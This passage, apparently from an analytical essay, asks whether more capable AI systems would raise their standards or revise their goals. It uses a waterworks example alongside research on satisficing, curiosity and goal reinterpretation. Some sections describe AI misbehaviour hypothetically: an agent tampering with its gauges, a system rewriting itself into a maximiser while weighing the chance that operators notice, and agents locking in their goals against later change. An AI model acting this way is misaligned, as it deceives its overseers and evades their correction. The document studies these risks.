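The gap now settles at (g − m)/α. With g at 10, m at 15 and α at 0.5, results settle 10 below the aspiration. With m at only 5, they would settle 10 above it. A designer who wants an AI never to be satisfied therefore has to set the required improvement (m) above what the AI can deliver (g).

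Falling results can have the same effect without any extra demand. If the town's river water gets worse and the system's results fall by 10 a round, the gap between those results and its aspiration settles at 20, because the aspiration is still based on earlier, better results. The system is then dissatisfied because it has become less successful, which is the opposite of what the claim about growing capability predicts.

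An aspiration can also apply to improvements instead of levels. Wall simulated organisations in which four managers each controlled three yes-or-no choices. A manager accepted a new combination only if it seemed to improve performance by at least the aspiration level, which followed a running average of past improvements with α at 0.5. A manager who ran out of options without finding an acceptable one could consider more the next time. When the managers' choices did not affect one another, their aspirations rose during the early gains and then sank to about zero as average performance reached 99% of the maximum. But they kept considering almost as many options as possible, because they could not tell that they had already found the best combination and took each failed search as a reason to search more widely.

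If the target is fixed, what matters most is whether the agent can reach it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied a program that repeatedly chooses between actions, each with an unknown chance of a reward. It values an action at

n × (E − R)

where n is the number of times it has tried the action, E is the average reward so far, and R is the aspiration level. Suppose it has tried one action seven times, with an average of 0.4, and another twice, with an average of 0.6. If R is 0.7, the actions get values of −2.1 and −0.2, so the program explores the less familiar one. If R is 0.3, they get 0.7 and 0.6, so it sticks with the familiar one, although the other has done better. The authors prove that if at least one action truly beats the aspiration level, the program will eventually choose only actions that do.

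Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, tested an equivalent program with an unreachable target. It had eight actions with randomly chosen chances of reward, and its target was a reward every time. Over 1,000 simulations, it never settled on an action, and its losses compared with always choosing the best action grew steadily. A version that lowered its target based on the evidence lost much less. So an agent whose standard never rises can still search endlessly if that standard was too high from the start.

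*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) describes learning agents whose aspirations follow a slow-moving average of their rewards but must stay within a set range. The upper limit stops the agents' standard from rising indefinitely, and the standard can stay within reach if the designers choose that limit well.

An agent that looks content may also be keeping its routine only because change costs too much. In *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, Attouch and Soubeyran (2009) model an agent that changes what it is doing only if the benefit covers at least a set share of the cost of changing. If its needs are limited and changes cost enough, it ends in a permanent routine, possibly with some frustration that it has missed its goal. Suppose the waterworks system requires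 the benefit to cover the full cost, and new pumps would bring a benefit of 4 a month for 10 months, or 40 in total. It would not install them if switching cost 50, but it would if greater capability cut the cost to 25.

### Habituation and comparison in learning agents

People often get used to improvements in their lives, which psychologists call habituation, and compare what they have with what they could have. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether these habits could help a simple artificial agent learn. The agent moved around a grid of squares and received 1 point for each step it spent on a square with food. It learned from a separate reward, which combined three parts:

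w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the number of points just received, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The middle part produces habituation, because the same food brings less reward once the agent has learned to expect it. The researchers tried many weights and aspiration levels and judged each agent by the food points it collected.

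On a grid of 49 squares, the best agent that learned from points alone collected an average of 1,322 points over 2,500 steps, while the best agent that learned only from comparison with an aspiration level collected 2,097. The comparison agent's aspiration was 0.9 and its weight on comparison was 0.4, so every step on an empty square gave it a reward of 0.4 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.36. It soon preferred unvisited squares, while the other agent wandered at random until it found food.

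Habituation also helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the best agent that learned from points alone collected 840 points, the best with comparison alone collected 2,669, and the best with both comparison and habituation collected 2,846. Agents that had come to value the old location less left it sooner when the food was gone.

Aspirations that were too high made the agent perform worse. On a larger grid, where the agent was moved somewhere else each time it ate, comparing rewards with its aspiration led it to assign very low values to the empty squares where it landed. In a simplified version, where eating sent it back to the start, it began to avoid the food so that it would not have to return, and took three steps to reach food on the next square. Lowering its aspiration by 10% halfway through improved its results.

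These experiments show that a demanding standard can speed up learning in very simple agents. They do not show agents raising their own standards, because the researchers set the aspiration level and the only useful change they reported was lowering it. Habituation changed the learning reward as the agents gained experience, but it never changed how many points food was worth.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, help explain why an agent can lose excitement without wanting more. They define an agent's happiness as the difference between how well things turn out and how well it expected them to. They prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, whatever it does. If the waterworks system always expects and gets safe water, it is never pleasantly surprised. But it has no reason to look for something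 else, because happiness in this sense only measures surprise, and its goal is still to collect as much reward as possible.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Surprise would matter much more to an agent that chose its goals by it. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes such an agent. It scores each possible goal by how much better it could do than it currently expects:

U = V − V̂

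where V is the value the agent can actually achieve by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. A goal that the agent has mastered scores zero, because it already expects to succeed. One that is far beyond it also scores about zero, because trying brings little progress. The most attractive goals are those it is just becoming able to achieve, so its goals would tend to get harder as its ability grew.

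Gershman also describes a version that gives a weight of α to value itself and 1 − α to U, so a goal's score is V − (1 − α)V̂. Suppose the waterworks system has mastered safe water, so V and V̂ are both 0.95, and has discovered a new goal for which V is 0.5 and V̂ is 0.1. If α is 0.3, safe water scores 0.285 and the new goal scores 0.43, so the system changes goals. If α is 0.6, they score 0.57 and 0.46, so it keeps treating the water.

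Of the mechanisms discussed here, this is the closest to Tegmark's robot that loses interest in building anthills. But it would make an agent move on to something else rather than demand better results on the same task. Such an agent would be poorly suited to running a waterworks, because it could lose interest in safe water once it could provide it reliably. Gershman reports no experiments and leaves open whether the method would work with a very large number of possible goals. The agent would also have this tendency because someone had designed it to seek better-than-expected results, so the proposal does not show that capability alone produces the tendency.

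### The comparison with people

The idea that a growing mind will want more is appealing largely because it fits human experience. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be above other people. Economic growth can satisfy absolute needs, but relative needs may be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. Keynes expected that within a century people would have met their absolute needs well enough to work about 15 hours a week. Rich countries have since become several times richer, but working hours have not fallen nearly that far.

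The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans overall had not become clearly happier as the country grew richer. He later attributed this to rising aspirations. In surveys from 1978 and 1994, Americans chose the goods they considered part of a good life and said which they owned. As people came to own more of these goods, they also wanted more of them. This is fairly direct evidence that people's standards rise with what they have, at least for consumer goods.

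The evidence on happiness is more disputed. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2008 that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and saw no sign of an income above which more money stops helping. Gershman, like Daswani and Leike, cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier than other people, but that study covered only 22 winners. A much larger Swedish study from 2020 found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Daswani and Leike also compared their definition of happiness with data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Their definition predicted the players' reported happiness about as well as a model based on total reward, so the test did not settle which was better. People seem to adapt to good fortune, but probably not completely.

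Even strong evidence about people would be weak evidence about an AI unless the same causes operated in both. A waterworks AI has no relative needs unless its training rewards it for outdoing other systems. The results of Dubey and colleagues suggest that habituation may have evolved because it helps animals learn, but their agents needed that help because they learned by trial and error and explored largely at random. An AI that could plan its exploration would need it less. A language model might instead pick up human attitudes to success from its training text. That would be a reason to test language models for rising aspirations, but aspirations acquired this way would not be a consequence of greater intelligence.

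### Moving baselines in training

Some common training methods seem to give an AI a standard that rises with its ability. A developer might have a language model answer the same question eight times, score each answer, and subtract the average from each score. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Early in training, two of the model's eight answers to a question are correct, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average leaves each correct answer with 0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. Later, seven are correct and the average is 0.875, so each correct answer gets only 0.125 and the wrong one gets −0.875. When all eight are correct, each gets zero and the model learns nothing more from the question. The average used as the baseline has risen from 0.25 to 1, but the developer's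 test for a correct answer has not changed.

The subtraction makes learning steadier without changing its aim. To see why, suppose a developer subtracts the same number b from the score of every possible answer. Training changes the probability p of each answer, and the average effect of subtracting b is proportional to

b × (sum of the changes in p) = b × 0 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in some must match a decrease in others. As Gershman explains, using the expected score as the baseline reduces random variation in training without biasing it. (An average that includes the answer being scored also makes the steps slightly smaller, but they still point in the same direction on average.)

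The baseline is part of the training procedure, and the developer no longer needs it after training. A model may learn to answer correctly without learning any tendency to compare each answer with its earlier ones. So a rising baseline during training is not evidence that the trained model has a rising standard.

Rewarding a model only for beating its previous result would be different, because it changes what the model gains from each result. If the waterworks system received x(t) − x(t−1) in each round, its rewards would add up to its final result minus its first one. It could then gain by doing badly at the start, which a fixed baseline would not encourage. To test whether a trained model has a rising standard, researchers would have to give it the same task at different levels of capability, keep the resources needed for further work the same, and see whether it stopped later.

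## How new knowledge raises new questions and widens a goal

A more capable AI will usually know more, and what it learns could lead it to resume work on a goal it had considered met. It might have new questions to answer, or find that the goal covers more than it had realised. How far it would pursue those questions depends on whether it wants the answers for their own sake or only for what it can do with them.

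### Curiosity as a final goal

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on artificial agents that seek knowledge for its own sake. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for a shorter way to describe it. Any regularity in the observations makes a shorter description possible. The agent's reward for finding one is

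C(old) − C(new)

where C(old) and C(new) are the lengths, in bits, of its old and new descriptions of the same observations.

Suppose the waterworks system's sensor log takes 10,000 bits. The system notices that demand for water follows a daily cycle, which lets it describe the log in 4,000 bits and earns it a reward of 6,000. It then links cloudy water to rainfall, which shortens the description to 3,000 bits and earns it another 1,000. If the shortest program that reproduces the log takes 2,900 bits, the system can earn at most 100 more from the log, however capable it becomes.

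New readings add to the supply only if they contain regularities the system hasn't found yet. Schmidhuber gives two examples of observations with no new regularities. An agent that stays in a dark room can already predict everything it will see, and an agent watching white noise on a screen will never get better at predicting it. His first design, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, so it could have kept an agent watching the noise. A year later he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction.

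Greater capability can shorten or prolong this kind of curiosity. A faster learner exhausts a set of observations sooner, but it may also find regularities that a weaker one would miss. A program that only counts how often each digit follows another would find no pattern in the digits of pi. A program that can search for algorithms could find a short one that generates the digits. It would earn a large reward for that discovery and then have nothing more to learn from them.

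Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any superhuman AI must keep producing things that are both new and understandable. They call such a system open-ended, which describes what it produces and not what it wants. Their definition involves an observer who watches the system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, some item T′ after T has

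L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

so that something harder to predict is always on its way. It is learnable if seeing more items always helps, which means that

L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

White noise is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned that all values are equally likely, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the screen to unrelated channels, the output is no longer learnable, because the old channels give no clue to the next.

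How long a subject keeps providing new knowledge can depend on the learner. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will keep learning until their memory is full. After that, they may forget what a derivative is and struggle with a calculus article they could once have followed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence with a better memory might find novelty in its own output for longer than people would. But any learner can run out of new things to learn in a narrow subject, or even in a large simulated world. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained on 25 billion possible variations of tasks in a simulated 3D world, and whose new abilities began to level off after about a month.

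Even if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, it does not have to want novelty. "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as one of its main examples. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that were new to the best human players, but its goal throughout was to win at Go.

### When there is nothing left to learn

If an agent has only a limited amount to learn, it will run out of information to seek. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent that will play one of K known arcade games. It needs at most log K bits of information to identify the game, so with 1,024 games, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough. But a robot that might have to work anywhere in the physical world typically faces infinite uncertainty, or at least more than it could ever store.

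Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove a result for agents whose initial uncertainty is finite. Their agent learns by sometimes letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. It does this with probability

p = min(1, ηG)

where G is the amount of information it expects to gain from the mentor, and η is a positive constant. Each episode therefore brings an expected gain of at least p × G, which is at least p²/η. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the expected sum of p² over all episodes must also be finite, so p has to shrink towards zero.

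The probability p that the agent consults its mentor need not shrink fast enough for the questions to stop. If p were 1/i in the ith episode, its squares would add up to only about 1.64, but the agent would keep consulting its mentor forever, at longer and longer intervals. The proof also assumes that the agent gave the true description of its world a nonzero probability from the start.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) covers agents whose only goal is knowledge, which means they don't have to balance learning against other work. One type seeks the most unpredictable observations, so it gets distracted by noise. Another seeks the observations from which it expects to learn most about which world it is in. An agent of this second type would never have enough if its world held more than it could ever learn.

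### What an answer is worth

Most developers want an AI that gets a job done, and Schmidhuber accepts that this is the real purpose of many systems. He would still build curiosity into them, because an agent that rarely gets a reward for its job could take a very long time to discover that curiosity helps. But for an agent that wants answers only as a means to something else, each answer has a maximum value that depends on the decision it would inform.

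Suppose the waterworks system must choose between two filters. Filter A is worth 0.9 for certain. Filter B is worth 1.0 with probability 0.8 and 0.4 otherwise, so its expected value is

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88

Without more information, the system would choose A. If it could find out exactly how good B is before choosing, it would take B when B is good and A when B is bad, which has an expected value of

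0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

Perfect information about B is therefore worth 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. No question about B can be worth more, because perfect information already includes the answer to every such question.

Real tests can be wrong. The table shows what a test of B is worth if it is equally likely to be right whether B is good or bad.

| Chance that the test is right | Expected value of the choice after the test | What the test is worth |
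|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.900 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.908 | 0.008 |
| 90% | 0.962 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.980 | 0.080 |

The 55% test gives some information about B, but the system has no use for it. Even a favourable result would raise B's expected value to only about 0.898, so the system would still choose A.

A more capable system could run more and better tests, but all of them together could not be worth more than 0.08. Once the system knows how good B is, learning why B is that good would not improve this decision.

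The maximum rises with the stakes. If the same choice applied to 50 towns of equal importance, perfect information about B would be worth 50 × 0.08 = 4. An answer can also inform several decisions. For example, chemistry that the system learns while testing a filter can help it choose pipes. An AI with a great many decisions to make could therefore have good reason to study most of science even if it had no curiosity.

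### New options

Suppose the system tests B, finds that it is worth only 0.4, and settles on A. It then discovers filter C, which is worth 1.0 with probability 0.5 and 0.6 otherwise. C's expected value is 0.8, so the system would not switch to it untested. But if it could learn exactly how good C is, the expected value of its choice would be

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

Perfect information about C is worth 0.05. If the time and resources for a thorough test are worth less than that, the system has a reason to reopen a settled decision.

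New facts about the existing filters don't always have this effect. The system could learn a hundred more things about B and still prefer A. A fact matters only if it could change which filter the system ranks best. Learning that A sheds plastic fibres and is really worth 0.3 would change the ranking. So an AI that knows more doesn't necessarily have to reconsider its decisions, but it has more reason to if it keeps discovering new things it could do.

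How much the system could gain by reconsidering depends on its final goal. If no filter can be worth more than 1, all future discoveries together can improve on A by at most 0.1. If B had turned out to be worth 1, the system would have had no reason to look at C, except perhaps to save money. If a filter's value had no upper limit, each discovery could be as large an improvement as the last.

### When the terms of a goal no longer fit the world

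In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that learns something new about the things its goal refers to. Suppose its designers gave it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which they defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It now has an "ontological crisis" because its goal uses the terms of its old model of the world, or ontology, and it must translate them into the new one before it can plan. Tegmark's AI that has to send souls to heaven is in a worse position, because nothing in its new model corresponds to a soul.

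De Blanc proposes a method of translation. If U is the agent's utility function in the old model, the agent looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old, and gives each new state s the utility

U(φ(s))

When a new state corresponds to several old ones, φ gives each a probability, and the agent takes the average. To find φ, the agent also looks for a map in the other direction, and chooses the pair of maps that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get almost the same prediction as it would from the original model. The two models should also give the same predictions of what the agent's sensors will show.

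De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one, but then learns that there are five. Its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to the same end in the old model. It matched the new middle square to the two old inner squares, with a probability of about a half each. The agent therefore still wanted to stand only at the right-hand end.

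This worked because the ends of the corridor look the same in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. A satisficer could then stop in the middle if its threshold was 0.5 but not if it was 0.6, even though the designers never said how much utility a middle square had. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

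A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the agent's model changes. A waterworks system whose only goal was for its gauges to show "safe" would never have to reconsider what the word means. But it could meet that goal by tampering with the gauges. De Blanc rejects this approach on similar grounds, arguing that designers care about the world outside the agent and that a signal is only a stand-in for it.

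### Whether the water was ever safe

Suppose the operators of the waterworks list 90 substances and set a limit for each. The system keeps all of them below their limits and counts the water as safe. It then learns that the water contains an unlisted substance that harms infants. The system now has more to do if "safe" meant harmless to drink, but not if it meant only that the listed substances were below their limits.

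| Meaning of "safe" | Last year's water | This year's water | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 listed substances are below their limits | Safe | Safe | Nothing new |
| Nothing in the water harms anyone | Unsafe | Unsafe | Remove the substance |
| Every substance on the operators' current list is below its limit | Safe | Safe until they update the list | Remove the substance once it is on the list |

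Under the second meaning, the goal has not changed. The water was never safe, and the system has corrected a mistake about it. We could check for this by asking the system about last year's water. If it now calls that water unsafe, it has learned that it never met its goal. If it says the water was good enough then but would not be good enough now, its standard has changed.

Totschnig raises a similar problem about goals that use obsolete words, such as "phlogiston", a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. An agent could read such a goal as the people who wrote it did, and conclude that nobody can achieve it. Or it could read the goal as they would have if they had known modern chemistry, which requires working out what they would have wanted. Lawyers disagree in much the same way about how to read old constitutions.

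New knowledge can also make a goal easier. If half of the waterworks' estimated remaining risk came from a mineral that turned out to be harmless, the estimate would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 without any work. New discoveries will often make a goal like "Nothing in the water may harm anyone" harder to meet, because a single harmful substance is enough to break it. They will often make "Find the town a safe spring" easier, since the town needs only one. Safety goals tend to be of the first kind, which may be why people expect them to grow.

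To fix the meaning of "safe", operators could record it in a formal structure outside the AI. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such a structure can set out where a goal came from, what evidence would show that it is complete, and who may change it. The system could then detect unauthorised changes. But the structure could not determine which values the system should adopt. A system that followed it strictly would leave the harmful substance in the water until someone added it to the list.

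### Arguments that an AI would revise its final goal

Totschnig argues that an AI that reinterprets its goal is in effect choosing the goal for itself, even if the wording stays the same. Exact technical language would not prevent reinterpretation. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and those terms depend on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. Nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will come to understand the world, or therefore how it will interpret its instructions.

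But a reinterpretation may change very little. Scientists have redefined the metre several times, each time keeping its length almost exactly the same so that old measurements would still be valid. An AI that wanted to preserve its goal would likewise have reason to choose the reinterpretation that changed the goal least. This should help with most of what people mean by safe water, but not with a word like "phlogiston", which has no close equivalent in modern chemistry.

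Totschnig also argues that a general AI would accept a goal only if it seemed valid by the values the AI recognised. Such an AI would understand what goals are, including that no one has reason to pursue a goal unless it serves some value. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible and maintains that it holds whether values come from the world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

The argument is weakest in its step from understanding a standard to caring about it. An AI could know that people expect goals to have a justification, just as it could know the rules of a religion it did not follow. If it judged every change by its present goal, as the goal preservation argument assumes, this knowledge alone would give it no reason to change. Totschnig could reply that such an agent lacks general intelligence. But then the conclusion follows from how he defines general intelligence,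 and a very capable agent that did not fit the definition could still keep its goal. And if values come from an agent's own will, it is hard to see why an AI already set on providing safe water should want something else.

Petersen's argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) starts from the fact that an instruction leaves many questions open. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible must decide whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip if the AI has left no paper for it to hold. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its final goal is.

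Petersen argues that an agent can learn that a goal is mistaken by aiming for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond question. This is a reply to the objection that the agent would need some standard to judge the goal by, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. On Petersen's view, there is no sharp distinction between discovering what one really wants and finding a means to something vaguer that one wanted all along. When Scrooge gives up money for good company, for example, he may have a new final goal or a better idea of how to be happy.

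Petersen draws on a design by Bostrom in which an agent considers several possible utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose the waterworks system gives a weight of 0.7 to "the listed substances are below their limits" and 0.3 to "nothing in the water harms anyone". The water meets the first description but not the second, and removing the new substance would cost 0.4. The expected utilities are

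leave the substance: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

remove the substance: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

so the system leaves the substance in. It then reads the minutes of the meeting where the operators drew up their list, and finds that they were trying to protect infants. It changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. Leaving the substance is now worth 0.2 and removing it is still worth 0.6, so the system removes it.

The system now demands more of the water, but it still weighs the possible goals by the same rule. Goal preservation would give it a reason to protect that rule, so Petersen's argument is compatible with the goal preservation argument. An agent has a reason to complete its utility function if it is incomplete, and to keep it once it is complete. Petersen admits that nobody knows how to write such a rule in enough detail.

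Petersen also thinks that coherence could make an AI ethical. An AI makes sure that its future selves will pursue its goals, and it would see that its designers made it to pursue their goals. Because software is so easy to copy and alter, the AI would find no sharp line between its future selves and other agents, or between its own goals and its makers' goals. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethics is. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

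That step is less convincing. An AI cares what its future selves want because they will carry out its present goal. It has no such reason to care what its makers wanted unless it already treats their wishes as evidence about its own goal. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) warns that artificial moral agents, even if people managed to build them, might not share human values, especially if they were autonomous.

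An AI that considered what its makers wanted could also conclude sooner that it had done enough. If a paperclip has to be something a person could use, there is no point in making more once the paper runs out. Petersen accepts that the argument would not apply to a goal simple enough to need no learning, such as making objects of an exact alloy and shape. An AI with that goal would have no reason to ask what the objects were for.

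### Language models that reason about their goals

Totschnig wrote in 2020 that existing AI systems understood too little of the world to question their goals, and gave the example of a self-driving car that knows only about road traffic. Language models know about far more, and their developers train them to reason at length. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines an agent built on such a model. After finishing part of a task, the agent asks why it was doing that part and finds the answer in the user's request. It might then ask why it carries out users' requests. That answer isn't written down, because the agent's tendency to help comes from training and exists only in the numbers that make up the model.

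The agent might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, and carry on as before. But it might also conclude that being harmless means forcing people to be safe. Herd worries most about an agent that asks how its goals would apply if it were in charge of the world, because little in its training would have resembled that situation. A waterworks agent could similarly decide that an instruction to keep the town safe also covers dangers unrelated to water.

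Training on long tasks discourages a model from changing its goal halfway through, since a model that does so fails the task. Herd expects this to create only just enough resistance to prevent such changes during training, because the pressure fades once they stop. The same training also teaches the model to examine its subgoals and work out what users really mean, and these skills could carry over to its main goals. But a model can reason about a goal without giving it up, just as someone can decide that their hunger serves no purpose and still be hungry.

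By September 2025, Herd had found no experiment on what happens when language models reason about their main goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which looked at whether models return sensibly from a subgoal to the goal it serves. Herd also led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 through a long conversation about its goals. The model needed a lot of prompting to examine them in any depth, but it came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting them. A single conversation full of leading questions can show that a model is able to produce such an idea, but not that it would in ordinary work.

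Herd also cites Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Even when given a specific task or role, the model drifted into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. So a long exchange can take a model away from its task, but in this case the model's standard for results did not rise.

### New needs that serve an old goal

An AI can also discover new needs without changing its goal or how it interprets that goal. Suppose the waterworks system estimates the yearly risk of unsafe water at 1 in 2,000, then learns that hackers have a separate 1 in 500 chance of taking over the pumps and contaminating the supply. The total risk is about 1 in 400, so the plant fails its standard of 1 in 1,000 and the system needs network security. The standard always covered contamination by hackers, but the system had overlooked that risk.

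Herd describes a threat of this kind that comes from inside the AI. An agent with several goals may realise that they compete for its time and that one could displace another. It then has a reason to decide which goals matter most and to stop its later self from changing them. An agent that had never tried to preserve its goals could therefore start doing so because of something it learned, and if it had misread those goals, it would protect its mistaken version of them.

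*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts people, who have biological needs, with AI agents, whose needs their developers will define. This may be true of final needs, if training produces the goals that developers intend, but it is not true of instrumental needs. The waterworks system could work out from its goal and the facts that it needs network security, even if its developers never specified that need.

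An instrumental need should disappear along with its cause. If an engineer disconnects the pumps from every network, a system that wanted security only to protect the water will lose interest in security, unlike one that had come to value it for its own sake. An instrumental need also has a maximum value, just as a question about filter B does. If safe water is worth 1 and unsafe water 0, removing the threat from hackers adds at most 0.002 to the system's expected utility, so the system would not give up more than that to remove it. As with other kinds of effort, this limit restrains the system only if security requires giving up something it cares about. And if the system has to protect the water indefinitely, it may keep discovering threats.

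A goal that an AI once counted as met can therefore come to seem inadequate without any new final need. The AI only has to notice a new threat or a better option, or learn about things that the goal already covered. Tegmark's version of the claim, in which an AI comes to find its old goal uninspiring, does require a new final need. Petersen's argument makes such a change plausible for an AI whose designers left its goal incomplete. For an AI with a complete goal, the claim depends on Totschnig's assumption that understanding what makes a goal valid would be enough to change what the AI wants.

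## Whether a satisficer would stay one when it changes itself

An AI could keep its final goal and still lose the limit that tells it when to stop. A satisficer has a reason to preserve its goal, and therefore its utility function, but its threshold may be a separate part of how it makes decisions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing an agent's utility function and changing its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Dropping a separate threshold would change only the policy. They prove that an agent goes on serving its original utility function, but this doesn't show that a satisficer would keep its threshold, because the proof covers agents that start out choosing the best action, and a satisficer often settles for a worse one.

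### Armstrong's argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has a very easy way to meet its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. His example is an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. The argument rests on an inequality:

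E[U if A maximises U] ≥ E[U if A satisfices U]

where A is the agent and U is its utility function. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes one with less. Now suppose a satisficer has a plan that would meet its threshold. It could turn itself into a maximiser, which would carry out that plan or a better one, so this would meet the threshold too. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier route. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless designers find an exceptionally good way to rule this out.

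The waterworks satisficer had a threshold of 0.85 and could buy a filter worth 0.90 or one worth 0.99. If it can also rewrite itself as a maximiser, that option is worth 0.99, because the maximiser would buy the better filter. Rewriting itself meets the threshold, but so does buying the 0.90 filter. The inequality therefore shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser, not that it would.

The argument holds only if other agents don't treat maximisers worse than satisficers, an exception Armstrong notes. Suppose the operators have a 20% chance of noticing the change, and would then shut the system down and leave the town with unsafe water. Rewriting itself would then be worth 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79 to the system, below the threshold.

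Rewriting itself must also be easier for the system than doing the job. That might be true if the system has to invent a new treatment process, but if it only needs a filter, it can order one. Greater capability makes both rewriting and ordinary jobs easier.

Finally, the agent must favour easy options, which a threshold alone doesn't ensure. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that a satisficer usually takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its choice depends on the order in which it considers options. If it looks at ordinary filters first, it may never consider rewriting itself.

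Yudkowsky puts the argument more generally in Arbital's *Other-izing*. If an agent approves any policy with an expected utility of at least θ, and expects a maximising version of itself to reach θ, it will approve becoming that version. It might also keep its own rule but build maximising components inside itself. He calls satisficing "reflectively consistent", because a satisficer will approve building another satisficer, but not "reflectively stable". His *Reflective stability* defines a trait as stable if an agent with that trait would build only successors that share it. Caring only about paperclips is stable in this sense, because a paperclip maximiser tries to build only other paperclip maximisers.

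A threshold can also permit too little effort. Suppose the threshold is an expected utility of 0.95 and the agent has a plan worth 0.98. If it follows a worthless plan with probability p and the good plan otherwise, its expected utility is 0.98(1 − p), which stays above 0.95 as long as p is below about 3%. A waterworks system with this rule could take a needless 3% chance of leaving the water unsafe.

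### A satisficer that has to change

A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by changing. Sally goes on a game show, and her target is an expected 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects

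½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would hold out for the 10, so by becoming one she would expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

She therefore rewrites herself before the toss. She must always refuse the 9, because if she accepted it with probability p, she would expect 9 − p/2, which is below her target unless p is zero.

Armstrong added the example to his post, and in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) he writes that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky because the two have different situations in mind. Yudkowsky's satisficer expects another satisficer to reach the threshold, while Sally knows that hers would not.

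Sally's problem arises because she judges each choice separately. If she chose a plan for the whole show and stuck to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would have no need to rewrite herself. Armstrong infers that satisficers that plan this way would often behave like maximisers anyway. He adds that a satisficer that couldn't work out every plan beforehand might become a maximiser as a precaution. A commenter replies that a satisficer that plans this way still differs from a maximiser whenever several plans meet its target. With a target of 8.5, for example, Sally could plan to take the 9.

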